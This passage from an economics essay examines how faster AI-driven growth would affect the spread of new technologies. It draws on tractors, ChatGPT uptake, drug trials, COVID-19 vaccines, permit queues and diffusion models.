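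Gertler and colleagues attribute this to limits on borrowing. A family that can't get a loan has to save for a refrigerator, and saving is probably easier from a large sum received within a year or two than from small amounts spread over many years. The result supports the link between growth and adoption, but only for products that shops already sold at prices poor families could nearly afford. A programme for some Mexican households also adds little to the demand for refrigerators, whereas a boom that enriched everybody at once might raise their price.

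Countries that grew fast have usually been catching up with richer ones, so it is hard to tell from them how fast growth would affect deployment at the technological frontier. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew by about 6% a year per person between 1960 and 1995. They had often taken longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as quickly as rich countries did. However, engineers and manufacturers abroad had already made products such as cars and televisions reliable and cheaper, so these countries could buy them without waiting for somebody to develop them, as a country at the frontier must.

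Early adoption may be one reason these economies grew fast, and not only a result of their growth. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

Japan's steel industry is a better case, because the technology was new everywhere. Steelmakers began using basic oxygen furnaces around 1950, and Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan's lag in adopting them was 5 years shorter than that of other rich countries, probably because Japan was building many new steelworks at the time. Firms are reluctant to scrap equipment that still works, but a firm that is expanding can buy the newest kind.

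Explosive growth could spread new technologies much faster, because more of the equipment in use would be new. Suppose 5% of old equipment wears out each year and all new equipment uses the new technology. If the capital stock grows by 2% a year, the new technology makes up 90% of it after 32 years. At 10% growth this takes 16 years, and at 30% it takes 7. This speedup doesn't require firms to scrap equipment early or learn faster. The calculation applies best to factories and power stations, and it assumes that the new technology is ready for every firm that wants it.

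No country at the technological frontier has sustained 10% annual growth for decades, so there is no clear historical evidence of how such growth would affect inventions that are still expensive and unreliable.

### Why farmers kept their horses

The American farm tractor shows how incomes can affect adoption by businesses. Tractors went on sale around 1910, but their number grew slowly until 1940 and much faster afterwards. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little after that, so price alone doesn't explain why farmers bought tractors faster in the 1940s than in the 1920s.

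Some economists blamed the slow spread of tractors on scarce credit, uncertainty or small farms. One study that Manuelli and Seshadri cite found that for every Corn Belt farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Manuelli and Seshadri instead attribute the delay to wages. Horses needed far more human labour than tractors did. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, a rise of about 7% a year. Horses therefore made sense until labour became expensive, when farmers switched to tractors.

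Manuelli and Seshadri's model leaves out learning, credit limits and every other obstacle. Farmers choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and workers each year. The model still reproduces the S-shaped spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960, which shows that an S-shaped curve alone is not evidence of slow learning. It doesn't prove that the obstacles were unimportant, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's numbers to fit the same history.

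The tractor's history supports the idea that growth speeds up adoption, provided that growth raises wages. If wages collapsed while output soared, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, employers would have less reason to buy equipment that mainly saves human labour, just as farmers had less reason to buy tractors in the early 1930s. Employers would still buy AI workers if those were cheaper than people, but a hospital with very cheap staff, human or artificial, would gain little from a device that saves nurses an hour a day.

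### How fast AI itself is spreading

By some measures, AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week less than two years after its release in November 2022, and 30% about six months later. If ChatGPT had followed the extrapolated trend for household products, it would have taken about 8 years to reach 10%.

ChatGPT spread this quickly while the US economy grew at its usual pace. Most people could use it for free, on a phone or computer they already owned, and could see within minutes what it did. In April 2025, only about 5% of its users paid for it. Updates to phone software spread even faster for the same reasons. Half of eligible iPhones had a new version of Apple's operating system after about five weeks. We can't infer much from either case about how fast a $1 million treatment or a household robot would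 spread, because people can't try those for free.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms are sampled. In mid-2025, Epoch AI used data from Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, to estimate that almost 40% of US businesses paid for AI products, but it warned that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters. A Census Bureau survey with a broader sample put the share of US businesses using AI at about a quarter in late 2026, and above 60% in computing and publishing, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

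Far fewer people use AI regularly than use it at all. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

People who use AI may be using it far more than before. OpenAI reported that the amount of text its systems handled grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024, while the number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold. Epoch AI concludes that use per person may have risen by up to 20 times, although part of the increase could come from longer answers rather than more work.

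In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of the companies surveyed reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown since the previous survey. Some benefits may not show up as profit, for example when competition forces companies to lower their prices. Still, if most companies had already rebuilt their work around AI, more of them would probably have reported an effect.

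## Approval, construction and organisational limits on deployment

A common objection to fast deployment is that a technology spreads only as fast as people can test it, approve it, build the infrastructure for it and reorganise their work, and that higher output does little to speed up any of these. The gap between using AI and rebuilding a company around it is central to this objection.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers invent AI methods, developers turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and people change organisations, laws and habits to make full use of them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the economic effects of AI to take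 decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of these limits lie outside the AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they restated the limits as the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation.

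Clancy takes a similar position in the Asterisk debate. He doubts that any single obstacle could prevent explosive growth, but expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent it together. One industry would wait for planning permission, another for training data, and a third for crops to grow.

The economist Tyler Cowen told Patel in a January 2025 interview that AI might add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He expects slow adoption of AI in government, health care and education, which make up a large part of the economy.

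These arguments are about delays in general. The effect of faster growth on each delay depends on its cause, and in particular on whether money can shorten it.

### Clinical trials and drug approval

Delays for new drugs are among the best measured. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, gives these averages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

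| Stage | Average years | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety in a small group | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3: large comparison with existing care or a placebo | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 | 8% |

The regulator's review takes only about an eighth of the total time for drug trials and approval. Even if AI did the whole review instantly, the average drug would still need more than nine years of trials.

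Much of a trial's length comes from finding enough patients. The number needed depends on how well the drug works. With the usual statistical standards, a simple comparison of two groups needs about

patients per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients (their standard deviation). A drug with a small effect (d = 0.2) needs 400 patients in each group, while one with d = 0.8 needs 25. More effective drugs could therefore have much shorter trials. A company can also shorten a trial by paying more hospitals to recruit at the same time.

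To learn whether a treatment still works after five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years, however fast the economy grows. Regulators sometimes accept an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but that sign may not predict longer life.

Besiroglu argues in the Asterisk debate that much more research effort would shorten such waits. Researchers could run many experiments at once instead of one after another, design each one better, and use AI to predict which drugs are toxic. Clancy replies that nobody knows how much this would help. Parallel trials save time when the delay comes from trying one drug after another, but not when researchers have to wait for a slow disease to progress.

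Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people. They illustrate what testing can reveal with a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in Epic's tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A faster approval process that skipped the hospital test would have spread a tool that didn't work.

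Companies can also move trials to places with lighter rules. In Australia, they need an ethics committee's approval for most early trials but only have to notify the national regulator. Foreign companies run first trials there partly for that reason. This shortens the early stages, but patients elsewhere still have to wait for their own regulator to approve the treatment.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

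The COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how much these delays can shrink when speed is extremely valuable. The table tracks the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus |
| 23 April 2020 | Trials in people begin in Germany |
| 27 July 2020 | The final-stage trial begins |
| 18 November 2020 | The companies announce the final result on effectiveness |
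| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the vaccine |
| 8 December 2020 | The first patient outside a trial receives it |
| 11 December 2020 | The United States authorises it, three weeks after the application |

The vaccine went from the first human trial to authorisation in just over seven months, about 17 times as fast as the average drug. Several things made this possible:

- The companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and regulators examined data as they arrived.
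- Governments removed much of the financial risk. In July 2020 the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised, so the company could prepare to make them before it knew the result.
- Scientists had already spent decades on the underlying technology and years on related viruses.
- The disease was common, and people caught it quickly.

Covid-19 vaccine trials were much faster because infections were common. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial with more than 43,000 participants. Its main result came from 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as many participants or ten times as long to record as many cases.

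Some rules stayed in force even during the COVID-19 emergency. Researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers to learn sooner whether the vaccines worked, but the first study to infect volunteers with the virus began only in 2021 and did not test a vaccine. Vaccine makers had designs within days or weeks of the publication of the virus's genome, so most of 2020 went into testing and production.

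COVID-19 vaccines were deployed faster than any other new medical technology on record because governments gave them priority, even though the world was in a deep recession, with output falling by about 3% in 2020. Wealth still mattered, since rich governments could pay for several vaccines without knowing which would succeed. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, or about 1.6 million a month. The harm from delay is rarely so obvious with other technologies.

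By the end of 2021, people had received about 9 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine. According to Our World in Data, about 58% of the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had. A year later, the share in those countries was still only about a quarter. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, a major producer, suspended exports during its own epidemic. Later there were plenty of doses, but many poor countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to deliver them, and some people did not want them. More income would have helped poor countries pay for staff and refrigeration, but it would not have directly made people more willing to be vaccinated.

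### Could biology advance by decades within years?

Amodei relies partly on the vaccine case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He argues that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He accepts that experiments take time and that rules slow them down, so he does not expect intelligence alone to cure diseases immediately. His argument has three steps:

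1. A large part of biological progress comes from a small number of discoveries and tools, such as gene editing and cheap genome sequencing.
2. Small groups of researchers often make these discoveries, sometimes years after they first became possible. Many more excellent researchers could therefore raise the rate of discovery, perhaps tenfold.
3. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly or not reliably. Treatments that work very well can pass much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

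The sample-size formula supports the third step for recruitment, but a trial must also run long enough for the treatment's effect to appear. A COVID-19 vaccine shows its effect within weeks, whereas a drug that prevents dementia may take years. Clancy lists waiting for diseases to progress as a bottleneck. The limits on experiments with people that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also directly relevant to Amodei's timetable.

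Some early evidence suggests that AI has helped more with designing molecules than with understanding disease. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the average. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% had passed, close to the historical rate by their comparison. The sample was small, and companies had designed the drugs with much weaker AI than exists today.

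Long trials would delay Amodei's scenario but not prevent it. Suppose AI produces 50 years of discoveries in five years, and each treatment still takes 10.5 years to test and approve. The first treatment would reach patients no earlier than it would have otherwise, but the last would reach them after 15.5 years instead of 60.5. That is slower than Amodei's 5 to 10 years but still an enormous acceleration, and it would come from faster research rather than higher incomes.

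### Permits and grid connections

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, objects that forecasts of explosive growth assume data centres need no time to get permits. Permits for large projects can take longer than construction. The US Council on Environmental Quality (2020), in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2018)*, found that federal agencies took 4.5 years on average to complete an environmental impact statement, the detailed study that large projects with federal involvement may need. Half of the statements took less than 3.5 years. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years, which agencies can extend.

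New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report in *Queued Up* that a typical US project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Most proposed plants never get built, partly because many developers file requests for several sites and later withdraw them. Grid operators still have to study those requests.

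Fast growth could make such queues longer. If a permit office's budget and staff are fixed, applicants wait longer in a boom. Suppose a grid operator receives 100 requests a year and can process 100. If requests grow by 30% a year and capacity by 5%, the backlog will reach about 595 after five years. Clearing it would take more than four and a half years at the operator's new pace, even if no further requests arrived.

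Extra spending can shorten this kind of delay more easily than it can shorten a five-year medical trial. Governments could hire more staff, and developers could pay for new lines or build their own power plants. AI could also do much of the paperwork, such as final impact statements, which average more than 600 pages. But some steps would still have to wait for the right season, such as surveys of nesting birds, which have to be done in spring.

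Applicants could use AI to draft an application in an hour, but opponents could use it to draft a thousand objections. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe this problem in law in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, where cheaper legal work need not give clients better results if both sides produce more of it. Unless courts and agencies also become faster, or limit what the parties may submit, the final decision may come no sooner.

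In an emergency, governments can change the approval rules. After Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Germany passed a law that exempted liquefied gas terminals from some environmental assessments. The first terminal opened in December 2022, less than ten months after the chancellor announced the plan. Part of the speed came from a simpler design, which used a leased ship instead of a permanent plant on land. The case shows that a permit can be granted within months when a government gives a project high priority, but most projects will never have that priority.

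Developers can also avoid some delays by building elsewhere. Texas connects new power plants faster than most US regions because it lets them connect before all the necessary grid upgrades are finished, and reduces their output when lines are full. Companies can often put a factory or data centre in a state like Texas, but a new railway has to serve the city that needs it.

### Reorganising firms

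*The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) gives the standard example of a slow reorganisation. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

Most early factories had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one electric motor saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter buildings on a single floor. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, factories also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they could learn how only by trial and error. An article in an IMF magazine (2025) predicts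 that AI will also require new kinds of organisation.

Faster growth would probably shorten part of this delay, as it did for Japan's steelmakers. David found that electric motors spread first in rapidly expanding industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, because those industries were building new factories. New firms can also adopt a technology without having to reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Proponents of fast diffusion answer that very capable AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That may well be true of an AI that can do everything a skilled employee can, since a skilled new employee becomes useful in months without the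 company redesigning itself first. But one new employee rarely changes how a company works, and the largest gains from electricity came from redesigning factories.

Reorganisation can also hide progress for a while, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work. Measured output falls to 90, which leaves out the value of the new process they create. If the redesign makes everyone 20% more productive, output rises to 120. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, so its path looks like a J.

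Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that if statisticians had counted such investments in computers and software, US total factor productivity would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The J-curve could therefore explain why widespread use of AI has had little visible effect so far. However, a technology that brings few benefits would look the same in its early years. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that slow early effects do not prove that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

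### People who would lose

Some delays exist because somebody benefits from them. In *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development*, Parente and Prescott (1994) built a growth model in which a firm has to pay to move to a better technology. It pays more in countries with larger barriers, which include legal restrictions, bribes, strikes and the threat of violence, and less as the world's knowledge grows. In later work they gave more weight to groups of workers or firms that use their legal privileges to keep a better technology out.

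Faster growth can shorten delays caused by barriers that raise the cost of adopting a technology. Suppose barriers double this cost in one country, and the cost falls everywhere by 2% a year as knowledge grows. That country then reaches any given cost about 34 years later than countries without the barriers. If the cost fell by 30% a year, the delay would be about two years. The calculation assumes that barriers only raise the cost, so it does not apply to a ban. Barriers may also grow if people demand more protection when technology threatens their jobs faster.

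Employers sometimes pay workers to accept change. *The Box* (2006), Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, describes a 1960 agreement under which employers on the US Pacific coast paid about $5 million a year into a fund for dockworkers, who gave up work rules that had blocked new machinery. Large gains make such deals easier to afford. But dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024, and their new contract bars fully automated terminals until 2030.

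Competition can have the same effect as compensation. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that when cheap Brazilian ore threatened to close iron-ore mines in the United States and Canada in the early 1980s, unions and companies dropped restrictive work rules, and output per hour doubled within a few years. Protected professions face less of this pressure. Curl and colleagues point out that rules on who may practise law can prevent consumers from using AI for legal help, however good it is, and foreign competitors are subject to the same rules.

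Local opposition has also become an obstacle to AI itself. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

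These votes are strong evidence of local resistance, but such measures reach the ballot mainly where opposition is already strong. Developers can still build in other towns or offer residents lower bills and more tax revenue. If many more places followed, the search for sites would slow the expansion of computing that explosive economic growth requires.

### Can rules hold back the whole economy?

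Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do most human work, regulation of AI is "unlikely" (which they define as a probability of 10 to 33%) to block explosive growth. They argue that the economic and military gains would be so large that governments would behave as they have with nuclear weapons, where international agreements have slowed the spread without stopping it. Nuclear power, which regulation has held back much more, is a worse comparison because countries gain less from it.

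Limits on developing AI would also become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given AI system fell by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and many more people could build one.

Their historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out, and Britain eventually lifted the bans. This is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence about restrictions on using a technology at home, because a hospital cannot easily hide an unapproved surgical robot and a company cannot secretly build a railway.

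Delays can last even when they are expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of US air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the costs of not modernising it have become enormous. A delay can do great harm to the public without harming anyone who has the power to end it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI that improves itself, likewise warns against assuming that "competitive pressures" will remove court cases, compliance rules and old computer systems.

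Samuel Hammond, an economist, argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that present institutions could not survive growth of this kind. He writes that breaking through them would mean "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change". He rejects China's growth of around 10% a year as a precedent because China started from a much lower income. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth considerably, but disputes the size of the increase. He is probably right that 30% growth would need very different rules on land, construction and licensing. But he does not show that introducing such rules would require violating property rights, since governments could instead relax planning laws or compensate owners.

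Besiroglu suggests that the rules limiting deployment could weaken if human labour lost most of its value. Workers would then lose much of their political influence, and the people who gained most from AI could shape the rules themselves. Clancy answers that this argument is circular, because AI would have to become extremely powerful despite all the bottlenecks before it could change politics enough to remove them. He expects governments to adapt their rules eventually, but through slow democratic politics.

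Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is about world output, which could grow explosively even if many countries kept strict rules. A few permissive countries could build many automated factories while in other countries patients waited for trials and towns refused new power lines. The estimate therefore does not establish how long any particular technology would take to reach the people who could use it.

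## Combining growth with delays in deployment

Adoption that takes decades does not necessarily prevent explosive growth, as Cunningham argues with a short calculation in *Taking AGI Literally*. Potential output is what an economy could produce if everyone made full use of the available technology. Suppose AI doubles potential output every year, but adoption is so slow that closing half of any gap between actual and potential output would take 20 years if potential stood still. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing even a small part of the gap more than doubles actual output. From then on, actual output also roughly doubles every year.

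### When actual output chases potential output

The calculation rests on this equation:

yearly change in Y = k × (P − Y)

Y is actual output, P is potential output, and k is the fraction of the gap that closes each year. With a half-life of 20 years, k is ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5%. Nelson and Phelps introduced the equation in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Their version uses levels of technology instead of output, and k rises with the education of the people who decide what to adopt. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) proposes the equation for countries that import AI instead of developing their own.

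If potential output grows at g a year, let G = ln(1 + g). The solution is then

Y(t) = f × P(t) + (Y(0) − f × P(0)) × e^(−kt), where f = k/(k + G)

The second term fades with time. In the long run actual output is a constant share f of potential output, so both grow equally fast. Actual output then equals what potential output was some years earlier, and the number of years is

lag = ln(1 + G/k) / G

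If actual and potential output both start at 1 and potential output doubles every year, actual output reaches 2.3 after five years, the figure needed for Cunningham's argument. It grows by 64% in the sixth year and 89% in the eighth, so it starts doubling yearly slightly later than Cunningham suggests.

The next table compares this kind of delay with a fixed delay, in which actual output equals potential output 20 years earlier.

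| Growth of potential output | Lag, 20-year half-life (years) | Actual output as share of potential | Lag, fixed delay (years) | Actual output as share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 64% | 20 | 67% |
| 10% | 14 | 27% | 20 | 15% |
| 30% | 8 | 12% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 4.4 | 5% | 20 | 0.0001% |

If the gap between potential and actual output closes with a fixed half-life, faster growth shortens the lag. The gap becomes very large compared with actual output, so closing 3.5% of it adds a lot to output. The economy still uses a smaller share of its potential than it did before growth sped up.

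The reply is weaker if potential output grows by 30% a year. If actual and potential output start out equal, then after ten years potential output is almost 14 times as large, but actual output is only 2.2 times as large. Actual growth averages about 8% a year over that decade and reaches 19% in the last year. So if potential output grows by 30% a year rather than 100%, we should still expect slow adoption to hold the economy back for ten years or more.

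The reply also depends on the exact form of the equation. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare it with a logistic version, in which catching up is harder for those who are very far behind. Leaving out any innovation of one's own, that version is

growth of Y = k × (1 − Y/P)

The term in brackets cannot exceed one, so actual output cannot grow faster than k. With Cunningham's value of 3.5% for k, the economy would grow by at most about 3.5% a year even if potential output doubled every year, and the gap between actual and potential output would keep widening.

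Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fit the data better. Their estimates implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. These results concern poorly educated countries following a slow-moving leader, so they are of little use for estimating k for companies that adopt AI. But they show that the first equation leaves out something that has mattered in practice. If each new user has to learn from existing ones, or each new factory needs machines from existing ones, the logistic version is more natural.

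Potential output may not keep doubling either. People have to pay for new AI workers and machines out of actual output, which at 100% growth would eventually be only a twentieth of potential output. The equation takes the growth of potential output as given, no matter how little of that potential the economy uses.

### Delays that do not shrink

Nelson and Phelps also described the fixed delay, but they thought it unreasonable that the delay should be the same however profitable the waiting technologies were. Cunningham makes a similar point about regulation, which would have to hold output further and further below its potential as AI improved, while the rewards for evading it grew. A fixed 20-year delay for the whole economy is hard to believe if potential output doubles every year, because people would be producing only a millionth of what they could.

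A fixed delay, such as a five-year medical trial or a legal notice period, is much more plausible for a single technology. Take-up is closer to the half-life model when some of the remaining users switch each year, for example because companies replace old equipment or reorganise one department at a time.

Some delays get longer when everything else speeds up, such as those at permit offices and grid operators with limited staff, and those in retraining. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of workers at once. Faster adoption of AI puts more displaced workers in the queue, and some give up looking for work. In the main scenario, shortening the transition by 70% raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8% to 26%. The faster transition then increases total market output only if the labour productivity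 gain still to come from AI is at least 12%.

### One technology with a limited number of users

Output can grow without limit, but the number of people who could use a particular treatment or machine cannot. If a fraction k of the remaining users adopt it each year, the share who have it after t years is

coverage = 1 − e^(−kt)

Growth does not appear in this formula, so total output can grow very fast while the technology spreads no faster than before. With the same 20-year half-life, the technology reaches 16% of the people who could benefit from it after five years, 29% after ten and 50% after 20, and it takes 66 years to reach 90%. If potential output doubles every year, actual output in Cunningham's model is 49 times its starting level after ten years, when fewer than a third of those people have the technology.

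Faster growth helps here only if it raises k. Reaching 90% within ten years would require a k of about 23% a year, nearly seven times as high. In theory, faster growth could raise or lower k. Chari and Hopenhayn's *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (1991) presents a model in which each technology needs its own skills, and faster technical change speeds up diffusion by drawing workers towards newer technologies. However, David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* notes that the promise of faster innovation can make companies wait for a better model. Higher incomes would raise k for products that people want but can't afford, but would do little for products that people distrust.

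### Adding up the stages

A technology that works still has to pass through testing, approval, the building of production capacity, a wait until buyers can afford it, and take-up. Stages that must follow one another add up. When stages overlap, only the longest one counts. Incomes, for example, go on rising during a clinical trial, so the wait for affordability starts on the first day. A simple version of the total is

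deployment time = testing + approval + the longest of (building, take-up, remaining wait for affordability)

The three cases below use invented but plausible numbers. Deployment ends when half of those who could benefit are using the technology.

For **a medical treatment**, trials take nine years, approval takes one, building the plants takes three, and take-up by doctors and patients takes five. As in the earlier calculation for a common condition, the price stays fixed at $1 million and the government waits until 1% of GDP would cover everyone who needs the treatment.

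In this example, **a household robot** needs two years of safety testing and approval. It costs $40,000 at first, the typical household can spend $10,000, and the price falls by 10% a year. Supplying half of all households takes 50 million robots. Makers produce 100,000 in the first year, and production doubles every two years if the economy grows by 2% a year, every 18 months at 10%, and every year at 30%. Even with robots in the shops, it would take nine years for half of households to decide they want one.

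In this example, a new kind of power plant requires three years of running a first plant, then three years for permits and grid connection, then two for construction. After that, all new power plants are of this kind, and they cover their costs from the start. Electricity use grows as fast as the economy, and 3% of old plants close each year.

| Case and growth rate | Testing and approval (years) | Building (years) | Take-up (years) | Affordable after (years) | Total (years) | What sets the total |
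|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, 2% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 135 | 135 | Affordability |
| Treatment, 10% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 28 | 28 | Affordability |
| Treatment, 30% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Testing |
| Robot, 2% | 2 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 17 | Building |
| Robot, 10% | 2 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 14 | Building |
| Robot, 30% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | Building and take-up |
| Power plant, 2% | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 22 | Building |
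| Power plant, 10% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 14 | Building |
| Power plant, 30% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Testing and approval |

Growth makes by far the largest difference to the treatment, but even at 100% growth the total would be 15 years, because testing, approval and take-up take that long by themselves. If the disease were rare enough for the government to pay for the treatment at once, the total would be 15 years at every growth rate, including 2%.

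Beyond that point, patients gain more from faster trials than from a richer economy. The ten years for testing and approval match the industry median for 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), a webinar by the health data company IQVIA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at 8.9 years, so development has recently slowed. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that idle gaps between trials add up to 17 months. Removing them would cut the total for the treatment from 15 years to between 13 and 14. According to the same report, the largest opportunity to shorten trials is in enrolment, which took 15.9 months in 2024.

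The result for the robot depends on the assumption that growth speeds up production. If production doubled every two years regardless, the total would be 17 years in all three rows. Production could also double faster than the table assumes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, where factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. Households might still have to wait, because a robot that pays for itself in weeks on a factory floor is worth more to a manufacturer than to most families. Once there were enough robots for everyone, the total would depend on how quickly households adopted them.

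Growth helps the new kind of power plant spread, as it did Japan's steel furnaces, because more of the generating capacity is newly built. But the table assumes that the permit office keeps up. If the office's capacity to process permits grows by only 5% a year, like the grid operator's in the earlier example, the backlog after five years of boom adds 0.7 years at 10% growth and 4.7 years at 30%. The totals become 14 and 15 years, so this kind of plant would spread slightly more slowly in the faster-growing economy.

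### Delaying the explosion

Binder accepts that technologies take time to spread, but thinks this matters little for his forecast. He writes that diffusion at worst "delays the explosion rather than stopping it". Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. He also expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks.

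A delay that happens once, such as the time companies need before they trust AI with a factory, means the economy follows the same path a few years later. A delay that recurs every time machines build more machines also lowers the growth rate. Suppose an economy would double every year if new machines worked at once and never wore out. If each machine takes two years to build and install, the economy doubles only every two years. If each takes five years, it doubles about every three years.

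Binder's own model includes such delays. If people save half of output and factories run day and night, energy production first doubles after 2.6 years when new capital works immediately, and after 4.3 years when new capital takes six months to start working. The six-month delay adds 20 months because it affects every round of building. The second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, so growth is still explosive. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* notes that delays matter more as growth gets faster. On the whole, the claim holds for total output as long as the delays in each round last only months or a few years.

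For someone waiting for a technology, a five-year delay adds five years to the wait, whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. If the economy grows 30% a year, starting that growth five years later also leaves it at little more than a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been on any given date. Everything that depends on income then arrives five years later too.

A five-year delay shifts a graph of output over a century only slightly to the right. But if an illness kills 100,000 people a year and a new treatment would save them all, the same delay leads to 500,000 deaths, and no amount of later growth makes up for them. Even if growth were 100% a year, someone with three years to live would not benefit from the treatment in the example above, because its trials alone take nine years.
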